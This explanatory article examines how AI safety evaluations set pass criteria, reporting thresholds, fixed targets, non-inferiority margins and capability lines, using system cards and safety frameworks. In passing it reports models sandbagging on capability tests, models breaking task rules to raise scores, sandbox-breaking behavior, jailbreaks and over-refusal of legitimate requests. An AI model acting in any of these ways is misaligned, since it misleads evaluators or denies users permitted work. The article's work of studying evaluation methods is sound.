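# Pass criteria and reporting thresholds in AI safety evaluations

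## What a safety evaluation measures and what passing it decides

An AI safety evaluation is a structured test of whether an AI system gives harmful responses, could help someone else do harm, or harms some groups of people more than others. A tester gives the system a set of prompts or tasks. A grader, which may be a person or a program, labels each response, and the tester combines the labels into a number. To turn the number into a verdict, the tester needs a pass criterion, a rule (ideally written before testing) for which results count as safe. The tester may also set a reporting threshold, the minimum amount of data required to publish a result or count it.

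OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic run much of this testing on their own models, as Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* reports. They publish the results in system cards, which Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* defines as technical reports on how AI systems are developed, evaluated and deployed. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, is more than 200 pages long.

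### What the tests measure

In the simplest harm test, the tester sends the model requests it should refuse, such as requests for dangerous instructions, and records whether it refuses, offers a safe alternative or helps. The failure rate is the share of test cases in which the system does the harmful or forbidden thing. Some developers instead report the share in which it doesn't. Anthropic's *Claude 4 1 System Card* gives Claude Opus 4.1 a harmless response rate of 98.76%, against 97.27% for its predecessor, Claude Opus 4. The failure rates are therefore 1.24% and 2.73%, so an increase of about 1.5 percentage points in harmless responses cut failures by more than half.

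A model that refused every request would have a failure rate of zero but would be useless, so developers also test harmless requests. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious cyber requests in its coding tool much more reliably than Claude Sonnet 4.6, but also refused more of the requests it should have answered. Single-prompt tests can also miss failures, because a model may respond well at first and then comply as the user reframes the request. Business Standard reports that Anthropic warned in November 2026 that single-prompt tests and refusal rates may not reveal how models behave in real situations.

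Capability tests assess whether a model could make a catastrophe easier to cause. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, lists the usual subjects: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, sophisticated cyberattacks, and autonomous AI research. It describes three methods. Testers can compare a new model's benchmark scores with those of a model that a developer has already judged safe to release. They can look for bottlenecks, which are skills a novice would need to build a weapon, such as laboratory technique, and check whether the model supplies them. Or they can simulate a large part of an attack, have novices attempt it with and without the model, and measure how much the model raises their success rate.

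A low failure rate on a harm test means the model behaves well, whereas a low score on a capability test is evidence that the model cannot do the dangerous task. That inability permits the developer to release it with lighter safeguards. A high capability score can also reflect a useful skill. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that in an OpenAI test on recently disclosed flaws in browser software, GPT-6.2 Astra ran code of its own choosing in 53.5% of attempts, compared with 31.5% for the earlier GPT-6 Astra. A firm looking for holes in its own products would welcome the improvement, but for OpenAI it was also a reason for tighter restrictions.

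A low capability score can also be misleading, because the model may have refused the questions or deliberately underperformed (sandbagging). Frontier Model Forum counts checking for both among good practices. A capability test on a version with safeguards could likewise make a dangerous model look harmless. Anthropic tests Mythos 5.1 without safeguards to measure the model's underlying ability, and Fable 5.1, with safeguards, to learn what the general public will encounter.

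Tests of unequal treatment measure the gap in results between groups, such as speakers of different languages. This gap can be wide even when the overall failure rate is low. Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 includes tests of political even-handedness and the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering, a set of questions used to detect answers that rely on social stereotypes. *Section 8*, a third-party digest of Anthropic's card for the earlier Claude Mythos Preview, reports minimal differences in harmless response rates across seven languages, including Hindi.

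METR, a non-profit evaluator, reviewed twelve companies' policies for their most capable models in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Only Cohere's and NVIDIA's policies list unlawful discrimination as a risk. The others concentrate on threats such as weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control.

### What follows from a verdict

A poor result on a harm evaluation does not necessarily stop a release. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 even though it gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models. The safety instructions that Anthropic adds to conversations on its own website improved the results there. In OpenAI's early tests, the GPT-6.2 models resisted attempts to get around their rules less well than GPT-6 Astra, and Infobae reports that the company adjusted the limits on what the models refuse.

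Capability results have more formal consequences. Nine of the twelve policies in METR's review contain capability thresholds, which describe levels of dangerous ability that call for stronger safeguards. Nine policies also set conditions for halting deployment, and eight set conditions for halting development. OpenAI's policy has two levels, High and Critical. A model that reaches High needs safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk before OpenAI deploys it, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it.

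Developers often release models that reach a threshold, but with restrictions. The GPT-6.2 models reached Critical for cybersecurity and High for biology and chemistry, and OpenAI released them with stricter default limits on risky cyber requests. The company acknowledged that the limits block some legitimate research into software flaws and that the new models are less useful than GPT-6 Astra for cyber tasks that the rules allow. Anthropic offers the same model as two products. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that safeguards on cybersecurity and biology allow the company to offer Fable to everyone, while organizations must apply for Mythos. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) adds that Fable blocks most biology research tasks and passes the blocked requests to an older model.

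A test result triggers a formal response only if a written rule requires one. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) compares two models from April 2026 on a cyber test called TLO. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the test in 2 of 10 attempts, OpenAI classified the model as High, and new safeguards followed. Claude Mythos Preview completed it in 6 of 10, but this triggered no protocol under Anthropic's safety policy because the policy had no cyber threshold.

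A threshold stated in words can leave similar room for doubt. Anthropic's CB-2 threshold concerns models that could functionally replace the rare experts needed to develop novel chemical or biological weapons. In one exercise for Mythos 5.2, graders estimated that participants would have needed 15 working days to reproduce their work without the model, up from 8.4 days for Claude Opus 5.5. Anthropic judged that the model had not reached CB-2. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with the decision but asked what higher number would have changed it. His complaint seems fair, because although expert judgment may well be the right way to decide such a question, outsiders cannot check the decision when no cutoff has been stated.

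Sometimes a test can't determine whether a model passes. A version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards scored within the range for one of Anthropic's thresholds on harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test used simulated people as targets and appeared to be so easy that it couldn't distinguish between strong models.

The remaining decision is whether to publish the results. This matters particularly for outside testers, who may have no say over a release but can compare companies' results. The security company Gray Swan publishes such comparisons in a tracker with 17 criteria, including bias. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports Gray Swan's results for a test of whether models break a task's rules to get a better score: 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

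### Wrong verdicts

A test covers only a sample of the requests a model will receive, so a verdict can be wrong even when the grader labels every response correctly. A false pass is a verdict of safe on a system that does not meet the standard, and a false fail is a verdict of unsafe on one that does.

Suppose the standard is a failure rate below 0.5% and the test has 3,000 prompts, so a model passes with 14 or fewer failures. A model with a true failure rate of 0.7% would average 21 failures, but by chance it would have 14 or fewer in about 7% of tests and receive a false pass. A model with a true rate of 0.4% should pass, but about 23% of the time it would have 15 or more failures and receive a false fail.

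The two errors harm different people. After a false pass, users and third parties bear the harm. A false fail delays a useful product or places restrictions on it that the true risk did not justify, such as OpenAI's limits on legitimate security research.

Testers express the uncertainty from sampling as a confidence interval. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated from the sample by a method that would capture the true rate at least 95% of the time if the test were repeated many times. Sometimes only the upper end matters. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026) studied an automated evaluation procedure that raised no false signals in 20 components. At 95% confidence, the upper limit on the true rate of false signals was still 13.9%. The procedure passed because the researchers had set their tolerance at 20% in advance. With a tolerance of 10%, the same result would have failed.

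### Three families of criterion

That 20% tolerance is a fixed target, a pass criterion stated as an absolute value that does not depend on how other systems perform.

A non-regression rule requires a new model to be no worse than the model it replaces, usually within some margin. Anthropic makes this kind of comparison when it describes the harm results of Claude Opus 5 as comparable to those of Claude Opus 4.8. *ReSI* (2026), which presents a method for improving a model's safety over several rounds of training, allows the share of harmless requests that the model answers in full to fall by at most 3 percentage points from the starting model. The validation set for this check has 50 requests, so the model may answer at most one fewer in full than the starting model did.

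The third family compares the new system's failure rate with that of a chosen reference system. The reference can also be people. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) considers the evaluation of bids for contracts and compares a person working with an AI system to two people working together. Across 200 synthetic cases, the rate of inconsistent decisions was 0.2% lower with the AI system. The paper concludes that the new arrangement is no worse and slightly better, though a difference that small is weak evidence that it is better.

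### An invented example

In an invented example, a developer wants to replace Model A with Model B and tests both on 3,000 independent prompts (none is a variation on another). It also tests a reference system on 3,000 prompts. The developer's fixed target is a failure rate below 0.5%.

| System | Prompts | Failures | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model B (new) | 3,000 | 18 | 0.6% |
| Model A (predecessor) | 3,000 | 30 | 1.0% |
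| Reference system | 3,000 | 45 | 1.5% |
| Model B, English prompts | 2,400 | 9 | 0.375% |
| Model B, Spanish prompts | 500 | 4 | 0.8% |
| Model B, Hindi prompts | 100 | 5 | 5.0% |

Model B misses the fixed target because it has 18 failures and the target allows 14. It passes a non-regression rule because its failure rate is 40% lower than Model A's. It also passes a rule that requires it to do better than the reference system, because it fails 0.4 times as often as that system.

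The verdicts differ because each criterion compares Model B's result with a different standard. The comparison with Model A shows that users would be better off after the replacement, but not that Model A's 1.0% failure rate was ever acceptable. Nor does the comparison with the reference system show that the reference system's rate is acceptable, and Model B would have lost that comparison with the same 18 failures if the developer had chosen a reference system with a failure rate of 0.4%. The fixed target doesn't depend on other systems, but if Model B's miss keeps Model A in service, users are left with the model that fails more often. A developer that chose its criterion after seeing the table could pick the verdict it preferred. Model B's miss of the fixed target is also uncertain, because 18 failures in 3,000 are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.4% to 0.9%.

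The choice of prompts also affects whether a model passes. Model B would have met the target on the English prompts alone, which make up 80% of the test. Half of the failures come from the other 20%. The Hindi failure rate is more than 13 times the English rate, but it is based on only 100 prompts, and a reporting threshold above 100 would exclude it from the published results.

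## Setting a fixed target

### From tolerable harm to a failure rate

A developer can derive a fixed target from the amount of harm it is prepared to tolerate. Suppose the developer in the invented example expects 10 million requests a day and estimates that 0.1% of them, or 10,000, will be harmful. With a failure rate of 0.5%, the model would give 50 harmful responses a day. To set a target, the developer runs the calculation backwards, starting from the number of harmful responses it can accept:

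target failure rate = tolerable harmful responses per day ÷ (requests per day × share of requests that are harmful)

If the developer can accept 50 harmful responses a day, the target is 50 ÷ 10,000, or 0.5%. If it can accept only 10, the target is 0.1%, which is also a goal set by MLCommons, an industry consortium that publishes AI benchmarks.

With the same traffic, Model B's failure rate of 0.6% would mean about 60 harmful responses a day, and Model A's rate of 1.0% would mean 100. Keeping Model A in service because Model B missed the target by 10 responses a day would expose users to about 40 more harmful responses a day than switching to Model B.

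Developers can count requests, but they have to estimate how many are harmful, and the share may change as a product reaches new users. If the true share were 0.2%, a failure rate of 0.5% would produce 100 harmful responses a day. Growth in traffic also increases the number of harmful responses, so a developer that wants to hold the amount of harm constant must lower the target failure rate as traffic grows. The calculation also assumes that the test prompts are about as hard to refuse as the harmful requests that real users send.

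Some harmful responses are much worse than others, which can justify separate targets for different kinds of harm. Suppose 10 of the 10,000 harmful requests each day ask for help with a biological weapon, and the developer will accept no more than one useful answer a year. Ten requests a day make 3,650 a year, so the target is 1 in 3,650, or about 0.03%. Even if the model gave no useful answers to 3,000 such prompts, the test could not confirm a rate that low.

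### Published limits on harmful behavior

Some published rules set numeric limits without a calculation like this one. xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025) set two conditions for releasing a model. The model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 of the restricted questions in an internal set of biology and chemistry queries, which xAI developed with the biosecurity organization SecureBio. Its dishonesty rate also had to be below 1 in 2 on MASK, a benchmark that compares a model's answers to neutral questions with its answers under pressure to lie. xAI kept both limits in its *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) that December, but neither appears in the version that took effect on June 30, 2026.

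In the first of these documents, xAI described the catastrophes it most wanted to prevent as events causing more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. It did not derive the 1-in-20 limit from that description, and the limit is hard to interpret on its own. A model could meet it by answering each restricted question about one time in 25, or by always answering the same 4% of restricted questions and refusing the rest. In the first case, a persistent user could eventually get an answer to any restricted question. In the second, the danger would depend on which questions the model answers.

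The limit on dishonesty was very loose, since a model could lie in 49% of cases and still pass. Even so, xAI seems to have made an exception to it. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes xAI's explanation that the MASK results for its coding model Grok Code Fast 1 raised no serious concerns because the company didn't expect people to use the model widely as a general-purpose assistant. The post objects that the limit applied to every model, whatever its use, and calls both of xAI's limits "near-meaningless." The objection to the exception is strong, because a developer that can excuse a result after seeing it doesn't really have a fixed target.

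China's national standard for generative AI, the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), has been in force since November 1, 2025. It requires at least 90% of a model's sampled outputs to be free of 31 listed risks. These include inciting people to overthrow the socialist system, discrimination, infringement of intellectual property and, for services such as medical information, gross inaccuracy. An appendix recommends a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, with at least 50 for each of 17 risks and at least 20 for each of the other 14.

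The appendix also recommends two more banks of at least 500 questions each, one that the model should refuse and one that it should answer. According to the website Tech Jack Solutions, testers draw 300 questions from each bank. The model must refuse at least 95% of the first set and no more than 5% of the second, so it can't pass by refusing everything.

The Chinese rule's 90% pass rate allows a 10% failure rate, which is 20 times the target in the invented example. The rule isn't necessarily 20 times as lenient, because a failure rate depends on the prompts used and on what counts as a failure. The Standardization Administration of China describes safety test questions as ones that can cause a model to produce risky outputs, so they may be harder than most harmful requests from users. Its list of risks also covers content that many developers elsewhere wouldn't count as a failure.

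The required percentage can also depend on how testers look for failures. For training data, the same standard recommends that people check at least 4,000 items of each type, such as text or images, and find at least 96% acceptable. Automated checks must cover at least 10% of the data and find at least 98% acceptable. The figure for manual checks may be lower because people notice problems that keyword filters miss.

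### Lines for notable capability

Developers use numeric lines differently in capability tests. In the card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic sets "benchmarks of notable capability" for tests related to its CB-1 threshold. A model reaches CB-1 if it could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use chemical or biological weapons that could cause catastrophic damage.

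| Test | Line for notable capability | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Long-form virology, task 1 | Above 0.80 | 0.81 |
| Long-form virology, task 2 | Above 0.80 | 0.87 |
| Virology Capabilities Test | At least 0.221 | 0.58 |
| DNA screening evasion | All 5 criteria met for all 10 pathogens | 1 of 10 pathogens |

The long-form tasks test whether a model can plan the whole process of acquiring a dangerous pathogen. The Virology Capabilities Test consists of multiple-choice questions, some with images, and its threshold is the average score of human experts. The last test measures whether a model can design DNA fragments that would get past screening by companies that make DNA to order. The table shows its threshold for "low concern," which requires success with at least one method, while "high concern" requires success with every method.

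Mythos 5.1 exceeded three of the four lines. Anthropic concluded that these results and its other evidence support the assessment that the model "may cross" the CB-1 threshold. It did not conclude that a score above 0.80 amounts to crossing the threshold, or that the tests had shown a novice building a weapon with the model's help. The scores also didn't lead to new safeguards, because Anthropic, as a precaution, was already treating earlier models as having CB-1 capabilities. No verdict follows automatically from exceeding the lines, so they are not pass criteria.

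In one of Anthropic's tests for CB-2, its higher threshold, the model studies a small set of RNA sequences with measured scores, predicts the scores of other sequences, and tries to design new ones that score highly. The biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics has given the same challenge to 57 people from the top of the US job market for machine learning in biology. Anthropic drew one line at the 75th percentile of these participants and another at the best participant's performance. Mythos 5.1 exceeded the first line in both prediction and design. It also exceeded the line on a second test, which involves predicting whether altered shells of a harmless virus will assemble correctly.

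Anthropic still judged that the model had not reached CB-2, reasoning that these automated tests are "necessary but not sufficient" for deciding. Experts who worked with the model found that it rarely came up with new ideas and was too optimistic about its plans. Some of its mistakes were hard for a non-expert to catch, such as guessed figures for yields and doses.

Low scores on these tests would have been reassuring. High scores remove that reassurance but don't prove that the model has reached the threshold. Anthropic's reasoning is consistent with this, but it means that once a model scores above the lines, the tests can no longer show whether it has reached the threshold, and the decision depends on expert judgment.

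### Test scores and real abilities

A score is evidence of an ability only to the extent that the test resembles the real task. Anthropic plans to drop the DNA screening test because it increasingly doubts that the results show whether the designs would work biologically. The automatic scoring may reject valid approaches and accept designs that wouldn't produce a functional virus. Mythos 5.1 scored more than twice the expert average on the Virology Capabilities Test, but answering multiple-choice questions is different from carrying out an experiment or noticing that one has gone wrong.

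Scores also depend on how the tester runs the test. When Anthropic recently updated its version of the Virology Capabilities Test, Claude Opus 5's score fell from 0.59 to 0.55 and Claude Mythos 5's rose from 0.56 to 0.59, reversing their order. Anthropic doesn't consider these differences meaningful. But Mythos 5.1 exceeded the line on the first long-form task by only 0.01, so a change of that size there could have put it below the line.

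Refusals can hide a model's ability, so Anthropic took several of its CB-1 scores from an earlier version of Mythos 5.1 that had not been trained to refuse harmful requests. That version still refused or underperformed on a small fraction of the biology tasks.

### When every model clears the line

A test is saturated when models score so well that it no longer separates them. On the updated Virology Capabilities Test, Opus 5, Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 all scored between 0.55 and 0.59, far above the threshold of 0.221, which is the expert average. Anthropic would learn almost nothing from seeing the next model exceed that threshold too.

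Recent models have beaten the best human results on many of Anthropic's tests of AI research ability, and Anthropic did not run these tests for Mythos 5.1. It relied instead on its staff's experience of using the model and on internal measures of how quickly its research is advancing. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic still assessed the risk from automated research as low, but with less confidence than before, partly because its most concrete tests had become saturated.

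Saturation also affects harm tests, where it means that every model passes. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) reports that the model refused almost all harmful requests in chat mode, even when testers used jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards). A failure limit of 1 in 20 would do little to distinguish the safer models among those that behave this well. Passing is still informative if the limit reflects tolerable harm, because a developer may only need to know that the failure rate is low enough. On a capability test, the developer usually needs to know how far above the threshold a model scored.

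### Thresholds described in words

Most companies describe their capability thresholds in words. METR identifies xAI and the coding company Magic as exceptions that heavily emphasized numeric benchmarks in the policies it reviewed. In its policy, as quoted by METR, Microsoft defends descriptions in words because they "offer important flexibility across different models and contexts" while understanding of AI risk is still developing.

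That flexibility makes verdicts harder to predict. Under Microsoft's policy, a model is medium risk if it gives "some assistance" to an expert developing a known weapon, and high risk if it gives an expert "meaningful uplift" in developing a novel one. Two careful reviewers could agree on everything the model did and still disagree about whether its help was meaningful.

Companies can make such descriptions more precise without reducing them to a test score. OpenAI's High threshold for biology and chemistry also depends on "meaningful" help, but it specifies a comparison with the tools available in 2021. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes the rare experts in its CB-2 threshold as a "small number" of leading specialists, and a well-resourced team would otherwise have to recruit one of them. The notes give hundreds as an example of a small number and suggest a comparison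 with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. A fixed date matters because a comparison with current tools would make each new model's contribution look small if earlier models could already do most of the harm.

A model reaches Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The threshold is also met if AI progress accelerates dramatically, which Anthropic defines as two years' worth of progress in one year, and automation is plausibly a large part of the cause. The baseline is either the rate of progress Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI or the fastest rate it has observed over at least three generations of models without such help, whichever is faster.

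For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reported that it had not seen a sustained doubling attributable to AI. But it removed many of the underlying measurements from the public version of its risk report because they are sensitive. Outsiders know the numerical threshold but can't check most of the evidence about whether progress has reached it.

Anthropic says it cannot yet specify in much detail which evaluations will determine whether a model has crossed a threshold. It prefers to require a strong argument for safety, but concedes that developers may disagree widely about what makes an argument good enough. Expert ratings can also vary widely. When three chemistry experts rated Mythos 5.1, two considered its help comparable to a knowledgeable expert's, while the third gave it 0 on a scale from 0 to 4.

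### The EU's acceptance criteria and safety margins

European rules push developers toward more definite criteria but don't require a specific number. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* is part of a voluntary code that helps providers of the most advanced general-purpose models comply with the EU's AI Act. The chairs who led the drafting assumed its obligations would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies. Providers may demonstrate compliance in other ways. The Commission can take enforcement action from August 2, 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

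Companies that sign the chapter must describe and justify how they will decide whether a risk is acceptable. For each major risk, they normally define measurable tiers based on the model's capabilities. At least one tier must be higher than the model has reached, so a company whose model has passed every tier must define a new one. The company may release the model only if it judges the risks acceptable. Otherwise it must restrict or withhold the model, add safeguards and assess the risks again.

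California's Senate Bill 53 has a looser requirement. In the passage METR quotes, the law requires large developers to publish a framework that covers how they define and assess thresholds for catastrophic capabilities. The passage allows thresholds with several tiers but does not require them to be measurable.

The EU chapter also requires a safety margin, a buffer between the result a company would accept and the level at which the risk becomes unacceptable. The company must consider whether the model could become more capable after the assessment, whether testers failed to bring out its full abilities, and whether users could get around the safeguards.

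In the invented example, the developer might worry that real users will cause failures twice as often as its test prompts do. To keep the real failure rate below 0.5%, it would require a test rate below 0.25%. Model B would then pass with at most 7 failures in 3,000, rather than 14 under the original target. For a capability test, the developer could set the threshold below the dangerous level, so that it has time to add safeguards before a model reaches that level.

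A larger buffer prevents some false passes but causes more false fails. Its size should depend on how much worse models have performed in real use than in tests, which a developer can learn only by monitoring them after release. Without that evidence, doubling the expected failure rate is a guess, though it may be safer than assuming the test is exactly right.

### The case for and against fixed targets

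The best argument for a fixed target is that other people can check whether a developer has met it. The critic on LessWrong could accuse xAI of disregarding its limit on dishonesty because xAI had published a number without exceptions. That accusation would be much harder to make under xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), which refers to risk tiers without defining their boundaries and bases the final decision on "an overall judgment" of the evidence. A fixed target also gives engineers a goal to work toward before testing starts, and a developer that wants a lower standard for its next model has to change the number openly.

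Any cutoff is arbitrary near the line, including one implicit in an expert's judgment. A model that answers 1 restricted question in 21 is hardly safer than one that answers 1 in 19, yet only the first would have met xAI's limit. The problem is more serious when the developer gives no reason for the general size of the number. If it publishes its estimates of traffic and harmful requests, and how many harmful responses it will accept, critics can dispute each figure. But arithmetic can't determine how many harmful responses are acceptable, and the people who bear the harm may choose a lower number than the developer would.

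Fixed targets can also become outdated, as the saturated tests show. Testers can keep the limit and replace the questions. China's standard recommends updating the question banks at least once a month, which makes it harder for a developer to rely on old answers. But this makes the target less stable than it looks, because 90% may be easier or harder to reach on the new questions than on the old ones. Testers can measure the difference by running the same models on both versions, as Anthropic did with the Virology Capabilities Test.

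A third worry is that developers will follow a rigid number over better evidence. A developer might release a model that met its target even though expert testers had found a serious flaw. It can avoid this by letting experts fail a model that met the target but not pass one that missed it. This rule suits harm tests, where testers can count failures and developers can estimate how many harmful requests to expect.

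The same rule would be too strict for capability tests like Anthropic's, because a model can exceed a line on a narrow task and still be unable to help much with a real weapon. In these tests, a numeric line works better as a trigger for closer investigation. So that the line still has some force, the developer could state in advance what further evidence would justify treating the model as below the threshold, and publish any such evidence it relies on.

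## Judging a model against its predecessor

### Three rules that sound alike

A developer that calls a new model "no worse" than its predecessor may have shown that the new model is better, failed to show that it is worse, or shown that any decline is no larger than a stated amount. The same test can support one of these findings without supporting the others.

In the invented example, Model B failed on 18 of 3,000 prompts and Model A on 30, a difference of 0.4 percentage points in Model B's favor. If the developer treats the two results as independent samples, the standard error of the difference is:

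√(0.010 × 0.990 ÷ 3,000 + 0.006 × 0.994 ÷ 3,000) ≈ 0.0023, or 0.23 percentage points

The observed difference is about 1.74 standard errors. If the two models had the same true failure rate, chance would produce a gap at least this large, in either direction, about 8% of the time. This two-sided p-value of 0.08 is above the conventional 0.05 threshold, so the difference is not statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval for the difference also includes zero, ranging from a true failure rate 0.85 points lower for Model B than for Model A to one 0.05 points higher.

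| Rule | What the 95% interval must show | Model B's verdict | Most failures Model B could have and still pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | The whole interval is below zero | Fail | 16 |
| Not significantly worse | The interval is not wholly above zero | Pass | 47 |
| Worse by less than 0.1 points | The whole interval is below +0.1 | Pass | 19 |

Model B narrowly fails the first rule. It would have passed if the developer had tested only for an improvement, because the one-sided p-value is 0.04. Either choice is defensible only if the developer makes it before seeing the results.

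The second rule is much weaker than it sounds. The developer could have reported no significant regression even if Model B had failed on 47 prompts, 57% more than Model A.

The third rule is a non-inferiority test, which medical researchers use to check that a new treatment is not meaningfully worse than an existing one. *Beyond Point Estimates* (2026) describes the version for prediction models. The tester assumes that the new model is unacceptably worse, and the model passes only if the data are inconsistent with that assumption. Under the second rule, the tester instead assumes that the new model is no worse, so the burden of proof falls on whoever suspects a problem.

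### Choosing the margin

*Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) defines the margin as the largest difference that doesn't matter in practice. The tester must fix it before seeing the data. The paper uses a margin of 2 percentage points to compare the accuracy of decision models, and advises a smaller one where a wrong action costs much more than a human review.

A margin of 2 points would be far too large for Models A and B. It would let a replacement for Model A fail almost 3% of the time, about three times as often as Model A does. The table's margin of 0.1 points is a tenth of Model A's failure rate. At the 10,000 harmful requests a day assumed earlier, it would allow up to 10 more harmful responses a day, and a developer can decide whether the new model's other benefits justify that increase.

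Model B passed with only one failure to spare. It had to do at least 37% better than Model A in the test to show that it was at most 10% worse, because 3,000 prompts leave so much uncertainty. A developer that wants a narrow margin therefore needs either a much larger test or a much better model.

### Why "no significant regression" rewards small tests

Under the "not significantly worse" rule, a developer could improve a worse model's chances of release by testing with fewer prompts. Suppose a different replacement for Model A has a true failure rate of 1.5%, which is 50% higher than Model A's. It would pass about 93% of the time with 300 prompts per model, about 59% of the time with 3,000, and almost never with 30,000.

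The non-inferiority rule creates the opposite incentive. With a margin of 0.1 points, the same model would pass about 1% of the time with 300 prompts and even less often with 3,000.

In *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback*, Zhang, Wu and Qian (2026) compared release rules in simulations. They divided the test into 32 slices, such as languages or groups of customers, with 512 examples in each. In one slice, the new model was worse than its predecessor by slightly more than the tolerance allowed. A rule that blocked the model only if it detected harm released it in 99.7% of trials, while a non-inferiority test released it in 2.6%.

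The first figure is partly due to testers usually requiring stronger evidence from each slice when they check many, to avoid false alarms. If a rule blocks release only when testers find evidence of harm, that precaution makes a harmful model easier to release. With a single slice, the model passed under this rule in 92.7% of trials.

The violation in these simulations was tiny, so many of the false passes would have done little damage. But Zhang and colleagues also consider a case in which the new model's score drops by 0.20, with a tolerance of 0.05 and a standard error of 0.10. That model would pass the "no detected harm" rule about 56% of the time and the non-inferiority rule less than 0.1% of the time.

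The stricter rule can block good models too. When Zhang and colleagues trained small networks to recognize handwritten digits, further training on all ten digits raised average accuracy from 94.8% to 95.9%. Every candidate they submitted still failed, because there were only 35 to 37 test examples per digit and the tolerance was 3 percentage points. Their procedure then keeps the old model, which is a sensible default if that model is acceptable. But the result is inconclusive and is very little evidence about whether the new model is worse.

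### Testing both models on the same prompts

A developer can learn more from the same number of prompts by giving both models identical ones. The developer can then set aside the prompts that both models handle well or both fail, since these don't help determine which model is safer, and concentrate on those where only one model failed.

Suppose Models A and B receive the same 3,000 prompts. Both fail on 15, only Model A fails on another 15, and only Model B fails on another 3. If the models were equally safe, a split at least as uneven as 15 to 3 would occur by chance less than 1% of the time, so Model B would be significantly better. If the models had no failures in common, the split would be 30 to 18 and the p-value about 0.11. The totals are 30 and 18 in both cases, so a developer that publishes only totals omits information that could change the verdict.

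Testing both models on the same cases also shows where the newer one got worse. *V$^3$AST-Bench* (2026), a safety benchmark for coding agents, compared Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.8 on the same 719 combinations of a task and the software that runs the agent. In 227 of them, the older model's work ended in a compromise at least once in four runs and the newer model's never did. The reverse happened in 7. Opus 4.8 is clearly safer on this test, but someone whose work resembles those 7 cases may be worse off with it.

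*Alteron* (2026), a tool for comparing versions of text classifiers, is designed to find such cases. It tests every version on the same inputs and uses a digital fingerprint to confirm that they haven't changed. In a pilot with three successive updates, it flagged 16 regressions, 11 of them serious enough to block a release. Some of the regressions appeared in versions that performed better overall.

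Testing two models on the same scenarios doesn't make up for having very few scenarios. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) compares old and new models on the same 40 scenarios. One comparison, between Grok 4.20 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, found a gap of 19.1 percentage points, with a confidence interval from 3.7 to 34.9. With intervals that wide, a regression of 10 points could easily be reported as not significant.

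### OpenAI's comparisons with GPT-5.6 Sol

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) relies heavily on comparisons with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI writes in the section on challenging prompts that Astra performed "on par with or better than" GPT-5.6 Sol across all safety evaluations. For requests that combine text and images, it reports general improvement and says that a regression on hateful content "is not statistically significant."

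That phrase describes the second rule. It may be accurate, but a reader can't tell from it how large a regression the test could have missed. A confidence interval for the difference would show this.

A separate cybersecurity table shows why "on par" also needs a margin. It includes GPT-6 Sol, a cheaper model released later in September as a successor to GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Model | Safe responses, production chat | Failure rate |
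|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.3% | 1.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 97.0% | 3.0% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 95.7% | 4.3% |

OpenAI calls the declines for GPT-6 Sol and the smaller GPT-6 Luna "modest regressions." GPT-6 Sol's safety score fell by only 2.6 points, but it failed 2.5 times as often as its predecessor. Astra failed about 1.8 times as often. OpenAI may not have meant its statement about all safety evaluations to cover this table, and it applies safeguards to cyber requests beyond the model's refusals. Even so, both models would have passed if the rule allowed a 3-point drop in score, but neither would have passed if it allowed only a 10% increase over the predecessor's failure rate.

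The choice of prompts can also favor the new model. OpenAI built its challenging prompts around cases that its existing models were handling badly. In a test of fixed jailbreaks, attackers had designed the prompts to defeat earlier models. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 5.8% of the high-risk biology prompts in that test, and Astra refused 97.3%. OpenAI says the older models' low scores are expected. Astra is surely harder to jailbreak with these prompts, but nobody selected them for success against Astra, so the gap probably overstates the difference a determined attacker would find.

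OpenAI took steps to reduce this problem. Half the jailbreaks came from an attacker whose prompts OpenAI had not used in training. It also ran tests with attackers that adapt to the model's answers, and Astra still did better than earlier models.

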